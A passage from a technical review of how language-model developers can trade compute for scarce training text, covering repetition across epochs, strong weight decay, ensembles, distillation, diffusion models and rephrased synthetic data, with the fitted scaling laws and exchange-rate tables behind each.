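ln R\* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(6 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.39, so R\* ≈ 4.0

Repeating the text can then add at most as much value as fresh text four times its length, so training on it is worth at most five times its length in fresh text, or 60 billion tokens. Four epochs are worth 3.1 times its length, and sixteen are worth 4.9 times. For a model a tenth of the size, with the same ratio of text to parameters, the limit is about 11 times.

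The ceiling that Qin and colleagues fitted keeps falling for models larger than any they trained. They conclude that four epochs are advisable only for models of around 3 billion parameters at about 20 tokens per parameter, and that larger models should use fewer. They fitted the same functional form to paraphrased text, where the ceiling falls even faster as models get larger.

Their experiments provide good evidence that the ceiling varies. When the formula used a constant ceiling, its prediction errors on runs left out of the fit were about 40 per cent larger. The evidence for the extrapolation is weaker. When they fitted the formula to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicted the loss of models up to 600 million, the typical error was about 8 per cent. That is respectable across a twentyfold range of sizes, but it is 16 times the difference that four epochs made in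 the 8.7-billion-parameter comparison.

That comparison also allows a rough check of the formula of Qin and colleagues. The 8.7-billion-parameter model had about five unique tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula gives a ceiling of 3.4 passes and predicts that four epochs are worth 2.7 passes over fresh data. The measured loss implies that they were worth about 3.4, which already matches the ceiling. The datasets and recipes differ, so this doesn't refute the formula, but it suggests that the ceiling falls more slowly with model size than the extrapolation implies.

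### Why the studies seem to conflict

Some of the apparent contradictions arise because the studies made different comparisons. Comparing a repeated run with a single pass over the same text shows whether to continue training, while comparing it with a single pass over an equal number of fresh tokens shows what the missing text would have been worth. In experiments by Chai and Xiong with 1 billion unique tokens and a model of about 1 billion parameters, four epochs lowered the loss by 0.09 bits per byte compared with one, which made repetition well worth doing, but the repeated tokens were worth only 0.59 times as much as fresh ones.

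The effect of model size depends on what stays fixed as the model grows. Chai and Xiong gave models of different sizes the same 1 billion tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they instead gave each model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number on web text stayed close to 4 from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They also trained models on 20 tokens per parameter, with half of those tokens drawn from a subset repeated eight times. In that setup, the harm from repetition fell by about a third between 45 million and 1.2 billion parameters.

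All three results follow from z = (R−1)N/U. Training a larger model on the same text leaves fewer unique tokens per parameter, so z rises. If the text grows with the model, z stays nearly constant, falling slightly because the embedding table makes up a smaller share of a larger model. Larger models therefore tolerate less repetition when the stock of text is fixed, but that claim is misleading for a developer who can collect more text as the model grows.

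The difference between measured and inferred values is harder to dismiss. Chai and Xiong's measured curves showed the value rising with tokens per parameter, but when they inferred the values from a fitted formula, the same runs showed no consistent trend. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that any error in their single-pass fit carries over into their estimates, which can therefore exceed 1.

### Disagreements that remain

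The studies still disagree about whether repeated text becomes more or less valuable as the amount of text per parameter increases. Chai and Xiong report that it becomes more valuable, while the formula of Qin and colleagues implies the opposite. Under that formula, repeats can add as much as seven passes' worth of text for a model with 600 million parameters at 5 unique tokens per parameter, but fewer than two at 160. Chai and Xiong include repeats when they count tokens per parameter, and Qin and colleagues do not. This difference cannot explain the opposite trends, because the two ratios are proportional for a given number of epochs.

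The training recipes may explain why the two studies found different trends. Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay, up to 16 times the common setting of 0.1, while Chai and Xiong used none. Without weight decay, a model with little text per parameter overfits quickly, which lowers the value of repeats where Chai and Xiong found it lowest. Strong weight decay suppresses that effect and could reveal another trend. The measured curves are better evidence than the fitted ones for the recipe that produced them. Yan and colleagues (2026) also found, in a mathematical analysis of linear regression, that larger datasets can be repeated more. But nobody has measured the curves with tuned weight decay, which a developer short of text would use.

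The studies also give different advice on how to spend extra compute when the text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend increasing both model size and epochs, with epochs growing slightly faster. Chai and Xiong recommend increasing both at about the same rate until the loss stops improving, near R_c. Lovelace and colleagues recommend putting all extra compute beyond a certain budget into a larger model, and training it for fewer epochs than before.

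Lovelace and colleagues attribute the older advice to the poor baseline. When they refitted it, the discount on excess parameters almost disappeared, and the same effective-data formula recommended larger models. This convincingly explains the formula's results, but Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla formula recommended, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss. The refitted formula recommends the opposite for the same amount of text. The direct test was only one pair of runs, but it used over 300 times the compute of the largest test by Lovelace and colleagues.

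The two 2026 recommendations conflict largely because they cover different ranges of training tokens per parameter. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters, 5.3 epochs and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but their calculation excludes runs with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter. With the same amount of text, Lovelace and colleagues got their best result from a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained on 0.7 tokens per parameter. A separate experiment by Chai and Xiong fits this explanation. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best loss kept falling as model size increased, from 0.999 bits per byte at about 250 million parameters to 0.964 at 2 billion, their largest model. The larger model needed four epochs, compared with eight for the smaller one.

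These small-scale results favour increasing both model size and epochs at first, then holding epochs at roughly three to five and using any further compute to increase model size. It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models, because the one large test favoured more epochs.

### How the repeats are arranged

The spacing between repeats can change a model's final loss even when model size, unique text and number of epochs stay the same. Chai and Xiong trained some models on the whole dataset once per epoch and others on one portion of it several times in a row before moving to the next. Repeating each portion in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than a few well-spaced epochs do. Shuffling the portions within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

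Concentrating the repeats on fewer examples also does some harm. One experiment compared two versions of the training data with the same total number of repeats. In the first, half of the training tokens came from text that the model saw twice. In the second, a third came from a smaller set that it saw four times, and the loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher. More extreme concentration does more harm. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times significantly degraded a model.

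The effect of repetition also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained the same small model on 200 million tokens from each of seven sources. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Sources with more predictable text generally tolerated less repetition. Developers can also partly make up for scarce text by adding a different kind. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python code and saw no decline on language tasks.

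All these studies count tokens as unique if they come from different documents, or from documents that remain after deduplication. But two news reports of the same event can contain much the same information in different words. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) relates this redundancy to repetition of a limited dataset. If near-duplicates in meaning act partly like repeats, a dataset contains less unique material than its token count suggests, and some runs described as single-pass already include repetition. Losing or adding redundant text would then matter less to a developer than the token count implies.

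### The exchange rate with repetition

When text can be repeated, offsetting a moderate cut in the amount of text takes much less compute than the single-pass formulas suggest. For each cut, the table gives the least compute that restores the loss of a compute-optimal single pass over the full text. In the columns with repetition, the developer can choose any combination of model size and epochs.

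| Share of optimal text | One pass only | Repetition, effective-data formula | Repetition, overfitting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.25 times the compute | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| A quarter | 4.2 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| A sixth | 72 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| An eighth | no amount is enough | 3.7 | no amount is enough |
| Data floor | 14% | 10% | 13% |

The first two columns of results use the constants of Muennighoff and colleagues. The last column uses the flexible formula of Lovelace and colleagues and starts from a model with 161 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, which is within the range of their experiments.

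At a quarter of the optimal text, the exchange rate is about 0.6 under the effective-data formula, compared with about 3.5 for a single pass. With the overfitting penalty, moderate shortages take even less compute to offset, because the formula no longer discounts the extra parameters, but severe shortages become harder to offset. In a severe shortage, each attempt to get more out of the text raises the loss, and the floor ends up close to where it was without repetition.

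These figures are for small models, and the formulas give different predictions for larger ones. If model size and unique text both increase tenfold while the number of epochs stays the same, the penalty fitted by Lovelace and colleagues roughly triples. The penalty stays almost constant in Chai and Xiong's main experiment and falls by about two thirds in another of their experiments. The only measurement here on a model above 5 billion parameters is the 2023 comparison at 8.7 billion. Repetition increased the loss by about 0.01 in that run, while the formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicts an increase of about 0.04.

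## Experiments with fixed text and unlimited compute

The repetition studies mostly examined how to use limited compute on limited text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when only the text is fixed. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. By the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that much text suits a model of only 10 million parameters.

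Kim and colleagues began with a standard recipe, choosing the best learning rate and number of epochs for each model size and leaving the other settings at common values. For a 300-million-parameter model, extra epochs lowered the loss for a while and then raised it. Making the model larger helped little. Going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters improved the loss by less than 0.1, and the largest model did worse than one with 600 million. The 600-million-parameter model was trained for four epochs and had a loss of 3.75. Its training took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the standard recipe offers no useful way to use more compute than that.

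### Weight decay

The remedy was much stronger weight decay. In the common optimizer AdamW, each update pulls every parameter towards zero by multiplying it by

1 − (learning rate × weight decay)

With weight decay, a parameter stays large only if the training text keeps reinforcing it. Patterns that recur across many documents are reinforced often, but the quirks of a single passage rarely are, so their effect fades. The default weight decay of 0.1 goes back to GPT-3 in 2020.

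Kim and colleagues searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together, separately for each model size. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for the smallest model to 3.2, or 32 times the default, for the two largest. The best number of epochs doubled at every size, to 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones. Loss now fell with every increase in size, and followed

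L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The exponent is about three times the one in the Chinchilla formula, so models approach the limit of 3.43 quickly. The one with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.04 of it.

The best settings for one model size did not carry over to others when the text stayed fixed. Using the smallest model's weight decay for every model made the loss rise again at some sizes. But when the text and model grew together, the best weight decay stayed near 0.8 and the best number of epochs near 16. A developer could perhaps find good settings on a small model and keep them by scaling the text and model in proportion.

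Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, confirmed the benefit with a slightly different architecture and only 100 million tokens. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model had a loss of 5.30 after one epoch and 3.34 after 16 epochs with a weight decay of 3.2. Part of that improvement came from more parameter updates rather than less overfitting, because one epoch allowed only about 380 updates.

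### Ensembles and the loss at infinite compute

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained the members on the same text, but with different random starting values and a different document order for each. To predict a token, they averaged the members' scores for each candidate. An ensemble of K models takes K times as much compute to train and to run as one member.

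Averaging two models with 300 million parameters each gave a lower loss than one model with 600 million, and averaging three gave a loss below 3.43, the limit a single model approaches as its size grows. Kim and colleagues explain this with a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li. Text often contains several clues to the next token, any of which is usually enough. A single model tends to learn one clue, while models trained separately learn different ones, and averaging combines them. Separate training seems to matter, because when Kim and colleagues trained ten members jointly as one system, the loss was only 0.02 lower than for a single model.

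The researchers extrapolated each method's trend to infinity and compared the losses that the methods approach. A comparison at a fixed amount of compute would favour the method that improves fastest at first, which may not be the best one for a developer with compute to spare. As the number of 300-million-parameter models in an ensemble grows, the loss approaches 3.34. It approaches 3.27 if each model trains for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay. Each model then overfits slightly and performs worse on its own, but the errors differ between models, so averaging removes much of them. When both the number of models and their size grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17.

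The data floor therefore depends on the recipe. According to the paper's fit, no single model trained with the regularized recipe could reach a loss of 3.32 on this text, whatever its size, but eight models with 300 million parameters each did so together.

### Where the factor of 5.17 comes from

Kim and colleagues also expressed these gains as a data-efficiency factor, meaning how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss. They ran the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, picked the best model at each amount, and fitted a curve to the four losses. The curve reaches a loss of 3.17 at a little over 1 billion tokens, or 5.17 times the original 200 million.

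This point on the baseline curve lies within the range the researchers tested, so only the 3.17 is extrapolated. To get that figure, they trained ensembles of up to five models at each of four model sizes, extended the trend at each size to infinitely many models, and then extended those four limits to infinitely large models. The last step fits three constants to four points. The best ensemble they trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a factor of 3.75. For a single regularized model, the factor is 2.09 as measured and 2.29 at the limit.

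Repeating the single-model fit with three sets of random seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02. An error of that size in the 3.17 would put the factor between about 4.8 and 5.6. But repeating runs doesn't test whether the trend holds beyond the largest model, so the measured 3.75 is the safer figure.

Kim and colleagues found similar factors with more text and predict that the gains will persist at larger scales, but the evidence for that prediction is weaker. Even at 400 million tokens, a factor of 5 means comparing with a standard recipe trained on 2 billion, which is outside the range they tested. Their fitted curves for the different recipes have nearly the same exponent (0.23 to 0.24) and nearly the same floor (1.89 to 1.96). If the exponents and floors were exactly equal, the factor would be the same at any amount of text, but four points per curve are too few to establish that.

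The lower losses corresponded to better performance on tasks. On three question-answering tests, the best ensemble scored about 9 per cent higher on average than the best model without the stronger weight decay. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running these tests, so they had not tuned the recipes to the tests.

### Distillation into a smaller model

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, but a developer can transfer much of its advantage to a single model by distillation. Kim and colleagues had the eight-member ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part real text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best regularized model of the same size. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's gain over the regularized model and took an eighth as much compute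 to run as the ensemble.

A model can also outperform its teacher. A 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71 generated text for a new model of the same size, which reached a loss of 3.43 when trained on both the real and generated text. When trained on the generated text alone, the new model did much worse than its teacher, with a loss of 4.07. Kim and colleagues suggest that the student combines what the teacher learned with what it learns itself from the real text, so the pair acts like a small ensemble. Unlike distillation from a teacher trained on other data, this method uses no outside text.

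### Further training on mathematics

The largest factor, 17.5, comes from a different kind of experiment, in which Kim and colleagues continued training a finished model, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on mathematical web text. They used only 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens available and measured the average score on three mathematics tests.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 24.3 |
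| 4 billion tokens, published settings | 30.6 |
| The same, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| The same, several epochs | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of four such models | 40.4 |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, published settings | 39.2 |

The ensembles beat the model trained on all the text, but the comparison favored them. Almost four of the ten points gained on the 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches (less text per parameter update), which the model trained on 73 billion tokens did not use. Part of the factor therefore reflects poor settings in the baseline. The factor also applies only to the extra mathematical text, because the original model had already learned from far more text before the experiment began. Kim and colleagues moved the result from the abstract to an appendix in the version published at the 2026 ICLR conference.

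The training may have used only a modest amount of compute. Four models together process 16 billion tokens per epoch, so four epochs would take slightly less compute than one pass over 73 billion tokens.

### What the gains cost in compute

For the models trained from scratch, compute is calculated as C = 6ND from the reported model sizes and epochs. Ensemble members are assumed to have trained for twice as many epochs as single models, except in the three-member row, where they used the single-model settings. The table includes the compute for generating text, at two operations per parameter per token. Factors marked "about" are interpolated from the reported ones.

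| Method, with 200 million tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to standard | Loss | Data-efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 600M parameters | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 1 | 3.75 | 1 |
| Regularized, 300M | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 2 | 3.57 | about 1.6 |
| Regularized, 1.4B | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 5 | 3.47 | 2.09 |
| Three regularized models, 300M each | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 6 | below 3.43 | above 2.29 |
| Student of a single 300M teacher | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 14 | 3.43 | about 2.3 |
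| Eight models, 300M each | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 32 | 3.32 | about 3.2 |
| Student of those eight | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 55 | 3.36 | about 2.8 |
| Five models, 1.4B each | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 47 | about 3.27 | 3.75 |

Using five to six times the compute is thus equivalent to doubling the text, and using about 47 times the compute is equivalent to nearly quadrupling it. But a developer who had the extra text would also need compute to train on it, so the additional compute needed to make up for missing text is smaller than these multiples. If the standard recipe trained a 600-million-parameter model for four to eight epochs on the larger dataset, matching that model with half the text would take 1.1 to 2.2 times as much compute, and matching it with about a quarter would take 6 to 12 times as much. These ratios don't strictly measure how well compute substitutes for text, because the recipe changes along with the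 compute, and some of the saving in text comes from choosing a better weight decay.

The figures leave out the search for good settings, which can take more compute than the final run. For one model with 257 million parameters, Xu and colleagues trained for a total of 504 epochs across 27 combinations of settings, and the settings they chose used 16 epochs.

The compute required also grows with the square of the amount of text if the number of parameters per token and the number of epochs stay the same. With 1 trillion tokens, each member of the five-member ensemble would have 7 trillion parameters, and training the ensemble would take about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Nobody has tested whether the gains persist near that scale. The largest models in these experiments had 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest dataset had 1.6 billion tokens.

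### Diffusion models on repeated text

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A diffusion language model trains on passages with a random share of the tokens blanked out, and predicts the missing ones from the text on both sides. The blanks fall in different places each epoch, so the model has different tokens to predict when a passage is repeated.

Diffusion models seemed much better than ordinary autoregressive models at learning from scarce text. In 2025, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni et al.) and *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al.) both found that diffusion models reached lower losses when the text was repeated many times. But both comparisons used the default weight decay of 0.1, at which autoregressive models overfit quickly.

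Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with weak and strong weight decay. The table gives the losses for three model sizes.

| Model and weight decay | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, default | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, default | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Ordinary, strong | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

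With the default weight decay, diffusion models clearly outperformed ordinary ones at every size. With strong weight decay, both kinds improved and the ordinary models did slightly better. Most of diffusion's earlier advantage therefore came from poor regularization of the ordinary models. Gao and colleagues (2025) had reached a similar conclusion with a 600-million-parameter model.

The small remaining gap does not show that ordinary models are better. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues reused the ordinary model's weight decay instead of tuning it for diffusion. The gap also shrinks from 0.11 to 0.02 as the models get larger, so diffusion models could have the lower loss at sizes larger than those they trained.

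At 257 million parameters, diffusion needed roughly 30 times as much compute as the ordinary model to reach about the same loss. The ordinary model trained for 16 epochs, or 2.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Diffusion's training schedule ran for 500 epochs, or about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, although the search for the ordinary model's settings used a similar number of epochs.

### Masking as an addition to ordinary training

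Xu and colleagues tested whether randomly masking tokens still helps an ordinary model that already has strong weight decay. At every step, they trained the model on two copies of each passage, one intact and one with up to half of its tokens masked, and gave the masked copy a weight of 0.4 in the total loss. The model still predicts the next token from left to right, and runs as usual once trained. Masking sometimes hides the details that identify a memorised passage, so the model has to rely on patterns that also hold in other text.

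The method lowered the loss at every model size on 100 million tokens. The loss fell by 0.006 for the smallest model (72 million parameters) and by 0.03 for the largest (1.4 billion). Processing a second copy of each passage roughly doubles the training compute.

Xu and colleagues estimate that masking is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text for datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, and 1.06 times for 100 million. These estimates compare infinitely large models with and without masking, and they depend on the formula used to extrapolate. At 200 million tokens, four formulas gave values from 1.06 to 1.47. At 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained, their fits imply that masking was equivalent to only 8 to 13 per cent more text. Doubling the compute for a gain that small makes sense only if text is very scarce.

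The task results are also less impressive than they look. The biggest improvement was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing scores 50 per cent. Masking raised the score from 45 to 55 per cent. Other scores changed by about two percentage points or less.

### A law that couples model size and text

Because the Chinchilla formula keeps its size and data terms separate, it implies that a given cut in the text raises the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text, with tuned weight decay and epochs, and found otherwise. Large models suffered more from the cut. They proposed a formula called SoftQ:

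L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

The idea behind the formula is that a model learns many small skills, starting with the most common. Either its size or its text can limit how many it learns, and ρ sets how abruptly the limit switches from one to the other. If α and ρ were equal, the outer exponent would be 1 and the two terms would add up, as in the Chinchilla formula. The fitted values, α = 0.14 and ρ = 0.80, give an outer exponent of 0.18. With an exponent below 1, a shortage of text raises the loss more when the model is large enough to have used the missing text. According to the fit, cutting the text from 400 million to 100 million tokens raises the loss by 0.26 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.44 for one with 1.4 billion.

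Xu and colleagues fitted the formulas to the three smaller datasets and used them to predict the losses at 400 million tokens. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' 16 regularized results better, with a typical error of 0.008 compared with 0.040.

The outer exponent changes the predicted loss but not which combinations of model size and text give equal losses. Those combinations depend only on the sum inside the brackets, which has the same form as the Chinchilla formula but with larger exponents, 0.80 for size and 0.70 for text. The elasticity of substitution between model size and text is 0.56 to 0.59, compared with about 0.73 for the refitted Chinchilla formula, so a larger model replaces missing text less well once training already makes good use of repetition.

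The next table applies this to a model with 257 million parameters trained on 400 million tokens for 32 epochs, the best number of epochs Xu and colleagues found. It gives the model size and compute needed to reach the same loss with less text and the same number of epochs.

| Share of the text | Parameters needed | Compute, relative to start | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 257 million | 1.00 | 0.3 |
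| 75% | 429 million | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 946 million | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 8.4 billion | about 16 | about 33 |
| 48% | no size is enough | unlimited | infinite |

Developers who start from a compute-optimal single pass can lose half their text with little effect, because they can repeat the rest. This developer already repeats its text, and no amount of compute would make up for losing much more than half of it unless the developer changed its training recipe again. Ensembles would considerably reduce the minimum amount of text needed, since Kim and colleagues estimate that they need less than half as much as a single regularized model to reach the same loss.

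Fitting SoftQ to the results of Kim and colleagues instead gives a floor of 54 per cent, so the two sets of experiments roughly agree at this scale. They disagree at larger scales. For an infinitely large model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the constants from one set predict a loss of about 1.0 and those from the other about 2.5.

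## Experiments that spend compute on writing new text

A developer short of text can also use compute to write more of it. The usual method is rephrasing, in which a trained language model reads each document and writes a new version, for example as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers. The developer then trains a second model on a mixture of the originals and the new versions. If the new versions work nearly as well as fresh text, the developer can get below the data floors calculated so far.

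Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced the method in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They used an existing 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, to rewrite 85 billion tokens of web text in short passages, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of the rewrites and the originals. It averaged 49.4 per cent across eight tests of general understanding, compared with 47.3 per cent for a model trained on 170 billion tokens of the original web text. They estimated that the method reduced the training compute needed by a factor of three, or the data needed by a factor of five.

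However, perplexity on the original kind of web text became slightly worse. The model improved on other kinds of text and on question-answering tests, so the rewrites mostly helped it learn things it learns poorly from web text, which is useful but not the same as replacing missing web text.

### The reported speed-ups

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rephrased text alone was no better than training on web text. When the training set was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was about 30 per cent. The baseline was unfiltered web text, which almost any cleaning would improve.

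The same caution applies to a result from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. *BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025) reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained partly on the company's rephrased text needed only 23.2 billion tokens to match the accuracy reached with 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text, a speed-up of 7.7 times. But the company had rephrased a high-quality selection from a different web dataset, so the speed-up reflects both better selection and rewriting. The speed-up was 2.7 times when compared with the strongest rival set of rephrased text.

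A smaller experiment in *BeyondWeb* is closer to the situation of a developer short of text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens scored 45.5 per cent on average. Training on 20 billion different tokens raised the score by 0.7 points, to 46.2, while replacing the second pass with rephrased versions of the same 10 billion tokens raised it by 3.7 points, to 49.2. The gain from rephrasing is hard to express as an exchange rate because it is not clear that any amount of extra web text would match it.

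Speed-ups also vary with scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to more than 2,000 models and found that filtering and rewriting changed the exponents as well as the coefficients, so which method works better can depend on the scale.

### Rephrasing compared with repetition

Qin and colleagues compared rephrasing with repetition on held-out text from the same corpus, which makes their result easier to interpret as trading compute for data. They had SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, write up to 16 versions of each document, then trained their models for one pass over the originals and the rewrites.

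With 20 unique tokens per parameter, rephrasing could add more than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, and less for models above about 190 million. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens, the fitted formula implies that unlimited rephrasing is worth about 0.7 times the original text, compared with 4 times for unlimited repetition. With fewer than about 8 tokens per parameter, the two methods were too close to tell apart for a model of that size. Qin and colleagues extrapolate from the formula that rephrasing becomes ineffective at about 7 billion parameters and above.

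That extrapolation rests on a single small rewriter, and the experiment never combined rephrasing with repetition, as a developer could.

### What the rewriting model already knew

SmolLM2 was itself trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 900 times the 12 billion in the example above. If its rewrites contain some of what it learned from those tokens, the developer has brought in outside data through SmolLM2, not just replaced data with compute.

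Maini and colleagues looked for such leakage by using a program to score how similar the rewrites were in meaning to the original passages. The scores were high, and they concluded that the rewrites added no information. But a rewrite could correct a fact or add a detail and still score high. Their largest gain was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where training on rephrased text alone raised the score from about 34 to 44 per cent. They suggest that the rewriting model corrected misconceptions as it went, which would mean that it added outside knowledge.

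A better argument against leakage is that larger rewriters, which presumably contain more knowledge, do not always help more. Kang and colleagues compared rewriters with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The 8-billion model beat the 3-billion model, but the 70-billion model was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse. Still, even a small rewriter has usually been trained on far more text than the developer's corpus contains, so this result shows only that knowledge beyond a certain point makes little difference.

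Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) give the clearest sign of outside data in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They used 10²² FLOP to train a 22-billion-parameter model on educational web pages, with SmolLM2's rewrites making up 32 per cent of the tokens. They then compared it with a model trained on the web pages alone. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on some of the 16 sources they tested.

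| Test text | Web pages only | With 32% rewrites | SmolLM2 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.682 | 0.673 | 0.711 |
| RedPajama mixture | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Programming languages account for a third of the average gain. The web pages contained little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of it. Rewriting did not help on ordinary web text. In separate tests of mathematics and code, rewrites alone worked best at large budgets, and SmolLM2 had trained on specialised collections for both.

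The table also helps explain why rewriting improved a 22-billion-parameter model, even though Qin and colleagues' formula predicts almost no benefit from the same rewriter at that size. Qin and colleagues measured loss on the kind of text they trained on, and the 22-billion-parameter model gained nothing on web text either.

Rewriting can improve the loss on the original kind of text when text is very scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) again used their 300-million-parameter model, trained with strong weight decay on 200 million tokens of web text. An outside model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, wrote 32 new versions of each document. The loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, equivalent to having 1.48 times as much text. Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadoc" raised this factor to 1.64. Splitting each document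 and inserting generated explanations of how one part leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

Kim and colleagues argue that knowledge passed on by Llama does not explain the whole gain, partly because more capable student models benefited more. The argument is plausible, but their experiment can't separate Llama's knowledge from other causes of the gain, because they did not train a generator on the 200 million tokens. They considered models at their scale too weak to follow rewriting instructions.

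### Generators trained only on the fixed text

Roberts and colleagues ran the missing comparison with more text, a fixed corpus of 5 billion tokens. They trained a rewriter on the corpus, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the original text alone, and it also beat its own rewriter.

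This is good evidence that spending compute on rewriting a fixed text can get more out of it. The size of the gain is less certain, because a better regularized baseline might reduce it. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on the originals alone got worse after three epochs, while the strongly regularized 1.4-billion-parameter models in the infinite-compute experiments did best with eight epochs on far less text per parameter. A rewriter must also learn to produce tables or tutorials on request, and any examples from an outside model would add some outside data.

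In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated new text without rewriting instructions. They searched the corpus for pairs of related documents and trained a model to write the second document of a pair given the first. They then used that model to write a large set of new documents, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on these and the originals. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the variety in the new documents comes from both the choice of starting document and the many related documents the model could write for each one.

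Training on newly written text beat repeating the corpus with equal training compute, and it achieved a significant part of the improvement that Yang and colleagues got from 20 times as much unique text. That does not make the corpus worth 20 times its length, because the model with all the extra text also had a limited compute budget and may not have needed most of that text.

Some researchers first train models on artificial patterns instead of text. These include strings of correctly matched brackets and the output of neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step under a randomly chosen rule. A computer can produce unlimited amounts of both, and neither draws on existing text, so any benefit must come from compute and the design of the patterns. Lee and colleagues (2026) reported that training first on such grids improved a 1.6-billion-parameter model's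 perplexity by 5.7 per cent.

*Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a similar gain of 5.4 per cent with a 400-million-parameter model. When the researchers then changed the random starting values of its embedding table, the ordinary model improved by 9 per cent and the artificial patterns no longer made a difference.

Adding the patterns to normal training still helped with 50 million or 100 million tokens of real text, but not with 1 billion. The patterns never lowered the loss when they took compute away from normal training. Even with only 100 million tokens, another pass over the real text was a better use of that compute. Generated text therefore seems to help mainly when it starts from real documents.

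### Distillation from a larger teacher

Ordinary training shows a model only which token came next. In distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to all the candidate tokens, so it can learn more from each token of text. Whether this replaces data with compute depends on what text the teacher was trained on. The ensemble experiments showed that teachers trained only on the student's text can help. A teacher trained on more text also passes on some of what it learned from the extra text, so part of the student's gain can come from data rather than compute.

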